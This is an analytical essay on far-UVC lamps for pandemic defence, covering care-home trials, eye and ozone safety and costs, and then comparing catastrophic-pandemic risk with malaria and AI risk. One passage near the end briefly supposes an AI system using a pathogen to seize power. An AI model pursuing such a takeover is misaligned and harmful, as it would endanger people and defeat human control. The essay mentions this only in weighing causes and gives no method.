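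*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports the best recent trial, which tested conventional ultraviolet devices in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four South Australian care homes. Each home had two matched zones. The researchers randomly chose which zone started with its devices on, then alternated between the zones each cycle for seven cycles. Residents had 227 respiratory infections with the devices on and 248 with them off. After adjustment, the rate was 9% lower with the devices on, but the plausible range ran from 23% lower to 9% higher, so the main result was not statistically significant.

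Shoubridge and colleagues then fitted a trend to the running total of infections and found 12.2% fewer infections a week with the devices on, a significant difference. Their conclusion that the trial demonstrated effectiveness is too strong, because they chose this analysis after extending the trial and the main outcome should count for more. But they had designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. As with the school bus problem, residents also spent time away from the devices, since they moved freely between zones and had none in their bedrooms.

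A Danish trial of far-UVC itself reports much larger effects. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared ten care homes without lamps, one with lamps in the common rooms and one with lamps in bedrooms as well. Infections that needed hospital treatment were 88% lower in the home with lamps only in the common rooms, but only 31% lower in the home that also had them in bedrooms, and that second result was compatible with no effect.

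The lamps probably did not cause most of that 88%. Each far-UVC group had only one home, and the homes were not randomly assigned, so anything unusual about a home can look like an effect of the lamps. The home with the best result cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other far-UVC home did so weekly. The count also included urinary tract infections, many of which come from a person's own bacteria. One listed affiliation is UV Medico, which made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues say the results are preliminary and that the weaker effect in the home with more lamps suggests bias or chance.

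They know of only one randomised trial of far-UVC against infections in care homes, for which Nix, Meeker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, published the protocol. It is under way in Nova Scotia. Two other trials should say more about germicidal ultraviolet in general:

- In France, researchers installed 848 devices in 12 nursing homes, some with hidden filters that block the ultraviolet so that nobody can tell which homes have working ones. According to the protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, the second and last period was due to end in April 2026.
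- In Australia, a trial of upper-room ultraviolet against COVID-19 in aged care began in November 2024. The Victorian Department of Health's *ELUCIDAR study* page says the organisers extended it by a year.

These results matter because current estimates vary so widely. One analysis that Founders Pledge cites suggested that better air in US public buildings could cut transmission of respiratory viruses by 30% to 75%. If each case would otherwise infect three people, a 75% cut would end the outbreak, while a 30% cut would leave each case infecting about two. If the 9% reduction from the Australian care homes were real and held everywhere, each case would infect 2.7 people on average. Even that would allow some extra time for vaccines, but it wouldn't stop an outbreak before anyone noticed it.

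### How much light is safe

More light inactivates more pathogens, so how useful far-UVC can be depends largely on the safety limit. The US limit for skin is about 20 times the international one. Görlitz led the main review of the subject, *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* (2023), with Justen and other colleagues. It concludes that current evidence supports using far-UVC within existing guidelines, but that researchers still need to find the upper limit of safe exposure, especially for the acute phase of a pandemic. The review calls for long trials at high doses and studies of how the harm varies with wavelength.

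In a more informal 2023 post, Görlitz was least worried about skin, because its outer layer of dead cells absorbs more than 90% of the light at 222 nanometres. The eye has only a thin film of tears, mostly water, and Görlitz reported unpublished results suggesting that this film gave almost no protection.

Later work supports that concern. In *Corneal safety assessment of germicidal far UV-C radiation*, Zamudio Díaz, Hülse and colleagues (2025) exposed donated human corneas, wetted with real tears, to several wavelengths. Far-UVC damaged corneas with a thin outer layer, and it reached deeper than it did in the pig corneas that researchers often use instead. The experiment may exaggerate the danger, because the donated corneas had an outer layer about half as thick as usual for a living eye, couldn't heal and weren't protected by blinking. It still shows that reassuring results from animals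 may not apply to people.

Germany's radiation protection commission (SSK) was already more cautious than Görlitz's review. In *Risks of using far-UVC radiation for disinfection in the presence of people* (2023), it judged the data insufficient to rule out health risks to the public and recommended legal regulation at least as protective as workplace rules based on the international limit. In a country that followed this advice, the 92% result would be a better guide than the 98% one.

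Far-UVC also makes ozone, which reacts with other chemicals in indoor air to form pollutants, including fine particles. In a July 2023 comment under *UVC biological vs. chemical risk tradeoffs*, Görlitz called this the hottest topic in the field and said the studies' findings seemed to conflict on how harmful it was. Görlitz also complained that few people had studied remedies such as carbon filters or more ventilation.

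Researchers have since begun to study ways of limiting the by-products. Goss, Frey and colleagues (2025) ran laboratory tests on removing them with air cleaners, which they believed nobody had demonstrated before. *Effects of Germicidal Far-UVC on Ozone and Particulate Matter*, a study in a conference room, concludes that using the lowest effective intensity with adequate ventilation may keep pollution down. This approach may suit everyday use, but it is less helpful in an emergency, when operators would want to turn the lamps up.

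In a 2023 post, Görlitz suggested lamps with two settings, a low one for normal times and a much higher one for a pandemic. If the higher dose threatened people's eyes, governments could require goggles, much as they required masks during COVID-19, though the defence would then no longer be fully passive. A commenter from Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy group, doubted that governments would buy lamps only for use in a pandemic, and thought the case for them would have to include reducing colds and flu in ordinary years. The Australian care-home result makes that case harder to make.

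### How much to stake on far-UVC

Görlitz's support for far-UVC is conditional. In his 2023 post, he argues that it matters for biosecurity only if people can achieve "widespread adoption of cheap, safe & effective far-UVC", and that it isn't worth substantial resources if only marginal improvements are possible. In 2023 a fixture cost about $500 to $1,000, and roughly 20 small companies sold them. The health advocacy group 1Day Sooner and the research organisation Rethink Priorities have estimated that upgrading the air in all US public buildings would cost $120 billion to $420 billion.

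Founders Pledge was more cautious in its late-2023 report on germicidal ultraviolet. It wasn't convinced that far-UVC would be more cost-effective than conventional lamps in many settings, and advised donors to be "wavelength-agnostic". Its researchers estimated about a 15% chance that health risks would provoke a reaction severe enough to halt whole-room far-UVC. They also argued against rushing, because catastrophic pandemics are rare and a public backlash against all ultraviolet could last for decades. Their top recommendation was lobbying governments to fund large trials of whether the lamps reduce transmission.

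Görlitz had only skimmed the report but called it "tremendously valuable". The two positions are closer than they look, since both want real-world trials before mass installation. They differ on whether far-UVC deserves special treatment, and a commenter from 1Day Sooner made a good case that it does, at least for research. Conventional lamps need less study, while the far-UVC market is too small to fund rigorous safety work, which may not happen without donors. Donors who fund installations can still be neutral about wavelength.

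Blueprint Biosecurity, where Görlitz is now a fellow, is following a similar plan. Its draft report on far-UVC proposes that researchers first establish which doses are safe and effective and then run large randomised trials. Blueprint has begun funding research through its EXHALE grants. UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025) says Blueprint expected the first results in mid-2026.

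Other plans rely less on any one technology. The "four pillars" plan that Andrew Snyder-Beattie promoted in 2025 combines protective equipment, buildings hardened against airborne pathogens, early detection and faster medical countermeasures. The first two overlap with Görlitz's broad defences, although Görlitz doesn't trust people to wear the equipment properly. According to the 2024 draft, the other two are likely to fall short in the worst cases. The plan came out after the last of Görlitz's forum posts, so the posts don't assess it.

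## How pandemics rank against global health and AI risk: rough comparative estimates

Görlitz explicitly ranks pandemics against other causes only once, in the July 2022 post *All moral decisions in life are on a heavy-tailed distribution*. Görlitz wrote that, "depending on your worldview (!)", preventing pandemics might be 100 times as important as global health, and reducing risks from AI might be 100 times as important as preventing pandemics. Together, those factors would make reducing AI risks 10,000 times as important as global health.

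In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are common enough to account for much of the total. Suppose half of all charities do more than one unit of good. If the amounts followed an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed, about one in a thousand would do more than ten units and one in a million more than twenty. In a simple heavy-tailed distribution, where doubling the threshold halves the share above it, one in twenty would do more than ten units and one in forty more than twenty. A donor who picked a charity at random would then miss most of the good they could have done.

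Görlitz used the two factors of 100 as an example of this pattern, alongside income, health programmes and ways to cut carbon emissions. The post gives no source or calculation for them. It was meant to persuade newcomers to think hard about a few big decisions, such as which career to choose, and to worry less about whether to take a train or a plane. That advice would be nearly as sound if the factors were 10 instead of 100. Görlitz also described the post's opinions as weakly held, so the factors are best read as illustrations.

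One commenter found the post "a bit blithe" about moral importance and asked what the term meant. The commenter worried that possible benefits and harms can differ in size. For example, a donation can do a lot of good but rarely much harm, whereas someone who goes into AI might speed up a dangerous technology. Someone replied that importance could be measured by how much a decision would improve if the person thought about it more, so that avoiding a harm counts as a gain. This addresses the asymmetry, but it measures the importance of decisions, whereas the factors of 100 compare causes.

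Biosecurity work can carry a danger that handing out malaria nets does not. In its donor guide, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Founders Pledge warns that discussing some threats could help someone carry them out.

### Expected deaths from pandemics and malaria

One way to measure importance is by expected deaths. Görlitz didn't do this calculation, but the 2024 draft contains the numbers for it. A 1% chance of 100 million deaths is one million expected deaths, or about 37,000 a year over the 27 years to the end of 2050. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026*. By this measure, malaria alone is about 16 times as important as catastrophic pandemics.

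Görlitz's figures are minimums, however, and the table shows the results of using other estimates. It counts only people alive today, assumes a population of eight billion, and treats all of Ord's existential catastrophes as extinctions, which overstates the deaths.

| Estimate | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of malaria deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Görlitz's minimum: 1% chance of 100 million deaths by 2050 | 37,000 | 0.06 |
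| Tournament's biorisk experts: about 6% chance of 80 million deaths by 2050 | 180,000 | 0.3 |
| Superforecasters: 0.012% chance of near-extinction by 2100 | 12,000 | 0.02 |
| Biorisk experts: 1% chance of near-extinction by 2100 | 1 million | 1.7 |
| Ord: 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in a century | 2.7 million | 4.4 |

None of these comes close to 100. Reaching 100 by counting only present lives would require believing that pandemics have about a 76% chance of killing everyone within a century. Higher probabilities and larger death tolls can therefore make pandemics more important than malaria, but they can't plausibly make them 100 times as important. Most of the people malaria kills are young children, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths would make a factor of 100 even harder to reach.

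Counting future generations changes the result much more. If extinction also counts as the loss of everyone who would have lived later, the experts' 1% gives a factor of 100 when the total loss is about 470 billion lives, or about 3,600 years of births at today's rate of roughly 130 million a year. The superforecasters' much lower estimate would require about 300,000 years of births, roughly as long as our species has existed. Many longtermists, who give great weight to the long-term future, would accept either number. People who think that those who never exist lose nothing would accept neither, so the table's figures would stay the same for them.

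So the qualifier "depending on your worldview (!)" is essential to the claim. Founders Pledge is more cautious. It says that valuing the long-term future makes biological risk "especially important", but that the worst pandemics matter from many ethical perspectives because a pandemic's harm grows so steeply with its size. The table supports this, provided the chance of the worst outcomes is closer to the experts' estimate than to the superforecasters'.

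### What one more person or dollar achieves

A cause can be more important than another and still be a worse place for the next person to work, because the first people in a field usually take the best opportunities. If doubling a field's workforce always solves the same share of the problem, the EA test of importance, tractability and neglectedness gives a simple rule:

value of one more person ∝ importance × tractability ÷ people already working on the problem

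Andrew Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies for the worst biological scenarios. His programme at Open Philanthropy had by then given out hundreds of millions of dollars and was spending most of its budget on prevention.

Because so few people work on catastrophic pandemics, neglect could account for a 100-fold advantage over malaria that Görlitz's minimum can't. If the two problems were equally tractable and about 165,000 people already worked on malaria, one more person on catastrophic pandemics would do 100 times as much good as one more on malaria. That many malaria workers is plausible, since one preventive drug programme reached 54 million children in 2024, according to the WHO, and that takes a great many health workers.

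But the comparison overstates the case for pandemic work. It counts only a small group of specialists for pandemics while counting everyone who delivers malaria care, and it leaves out the hospitals and vaccine factories that would help in an extreme pandemic. Malaria work also has a record of success, with the number of countries where the disease is endemic falling from 108 to 80 between 2000 and 2024. By contrast, trials have not yet shown convincingly that ultraviolet lamps prevent many infections. Besides, neglect affects the value of extra work, not the importance that Görlitz's factors describe.

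Simon Grimm, who worked with Görlitz on the map of organisations and commented on a draft of the 2022 post, wrote a forum comment under the name slg that compared biosecurity with AI in this way. Grimm used Ord's estimates of the risk over a century, 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, which make AI three times as important. But 18% of engaged effective altruists worked on AI and 4% on biosecurity, a ratio of 4.5. By the rule above, one more person would then do about 1.5 times as much good in biosecurity as in AI.

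Grimm, who disclosed working in biosecurity, was "moderately confident" that more people should move into the field but admitted that the calculation left out a lot of nuance. In another comment, Grimm thought it reasonable to roughly double biosecurity's share. The calculation supports a slightly smaller increase, because with AI's share fixed at 18%, biosecurity's advantage disappears once its share reaches 6%, and at 8% the next person would do more good in AI. Doubling makes sense only if biosecurity is also more tractable.

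The result is also sensitive to the inputs. The staffing shares are several years old and cover only effective altruists, but most people working on either problem are outside that movement. The risk ratio matters even more. With Görlitz's ratio of 100 instead of Ord's 3, one more person would do about 22 times as much good in AI as in biosecurity.

### The case for choosing biosecurity over AI

Snyder-Beattie had to make this choice while working at an Oxford institute that studied existential risk, where he says everyone was focused on AI and very few people on biosecurity. He told 80,000 Hours that he chose biosecurity because it was very tractable and extremely neglected, and because he didn't think it was more than an order of magnitude less important than AI. As an example, he compared a 30% chance of extinction from AI with 1% to 3% from biology. Those figures make AI 10 to 30 times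 as important, which is within an order of magnitude only if the risk from biology is 3%.

If the two problems were equally tractable, an additional person would do more good in biosecurity only once more than 1,000 to 3,000 people were working full-time on AI. Snyder-Beattie doesn't give a number for AI, but he thinks biosecurity is unusually tractable. His team believes its four-part plan could cut the biological risk by at least half, or 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. An AI programme would have to remove only about 2% to 5% of a 30% risk to achieve as much. The main disagreement is over whether that is easier or harder than halving the biological risk, and comparing the sizes of the risks doesn't settle it.

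Snyder-Beattie's colleague Ajeya Cotra reached a similar conclusion from the AI side. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Cotra (2025) put the existential risk at 20% to 30% from AI and 1% to 3% from biology, but argued that many generalists working on AI (people good at operations, writing or analysis) should probably switch to biosecurity. Cotra thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work, such as stockpiling protective equipment, whereas people in AI often struggle to tell whether their work is "actually important and net positive". The commenter's point about harms applies here too, because a job with a higher possible benefit may be worth less if it could also make things worse.

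Cotra largely deferred to Snyder-Beattie on the size of the biological risk, so their two estimates aren't independent evidence. julianhazell was "quite confident" in recommending that generalists consider biosecurity, but admitted not having thought about it much (*julianhazell's quick takes*).

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who replied to Cotra, asked whether the 1% to 3% included biological catastrophes that AI helped to cause. Cotra guessed that it included people using AI to make weapons but not an AI system using a pathogen to seize power. Defences against pathogens would help in both cases, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of biosecurity. Lifland also objected that counting only existential risk leaves out the good that well-managed AI could do. Cotra agreed that this was a much stronger reason to work on AI for people who were motivated by it and suited to such work, but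 said that most generalists in the field were working on AI takeover and more ordinary misuse, which are easier to compare with biological risk.

David Thorstad raised his doubts about the biological estimate here too, and said he'd found it very hard to get anyone to tell him what they were worried about. Snyder-Beattie answered with mirror life. All known organisms build their DNA and proteins from molecules with a particular handedness, like a left or right glove. Scientists might one day build bacteria from the mirror-image molecules, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise these bacteria.

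That gives Thorstad a specific threat to examine, but it supports only a small part of the estimate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Snyder-Beattie said he had once put the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1% to 2%. He thought it might have fallen to 0.25% after scientists, including most of those who had wanted to build the bacteria, came out against doing so. At least three-quarters of his 1% to 3% must therefore come from other threats. If he is right that the risk fell this much, mirror bacteria are a good example of tractability, because a small number of scientists removed a large part of the risk mainly by persuading their colleagues.

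The forum post *Longtermists should work on AI* takes the opposite view from Cotra. Its author is more than 75% confident that people who think most moral value lies in the future should strongly consider working on AI or on things that influence it, and says the severity of biological risks is the main point that could change this conclusion. Giving great weight to future people is the surest way to rank pandemics far above malaria, but it also strengthens the case for AI if AI is the likelier cause of extinction. In that case, pandemics come first only if an additional person or dollar would do much more good there.

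Görlitz doesn't explain in his 2022 post or his current forum profile why he works on biosecurity after suggesting that AI might be 100 times as important. The January 2023 version of his profile offers advice on getting from medical school into biosecurity research, and his comments from that year mention existential risk from AI only in passing.

Personal fit is a plausible explanation, since three years of clinical medicine are more useful for studying what ultraviolet light does to skin than for research on AI. With Ord's figures, Grimm's calculation favours biosecurity even without an advantage in fit. If AI is 10 times as important, someone would have to be a little over twice as productive in biosecurity as in AI to justify choosing it, which is easy to believe of a medical student. Görlitz's own factor of 100, taken literally, would require them to be 22 times as productive.
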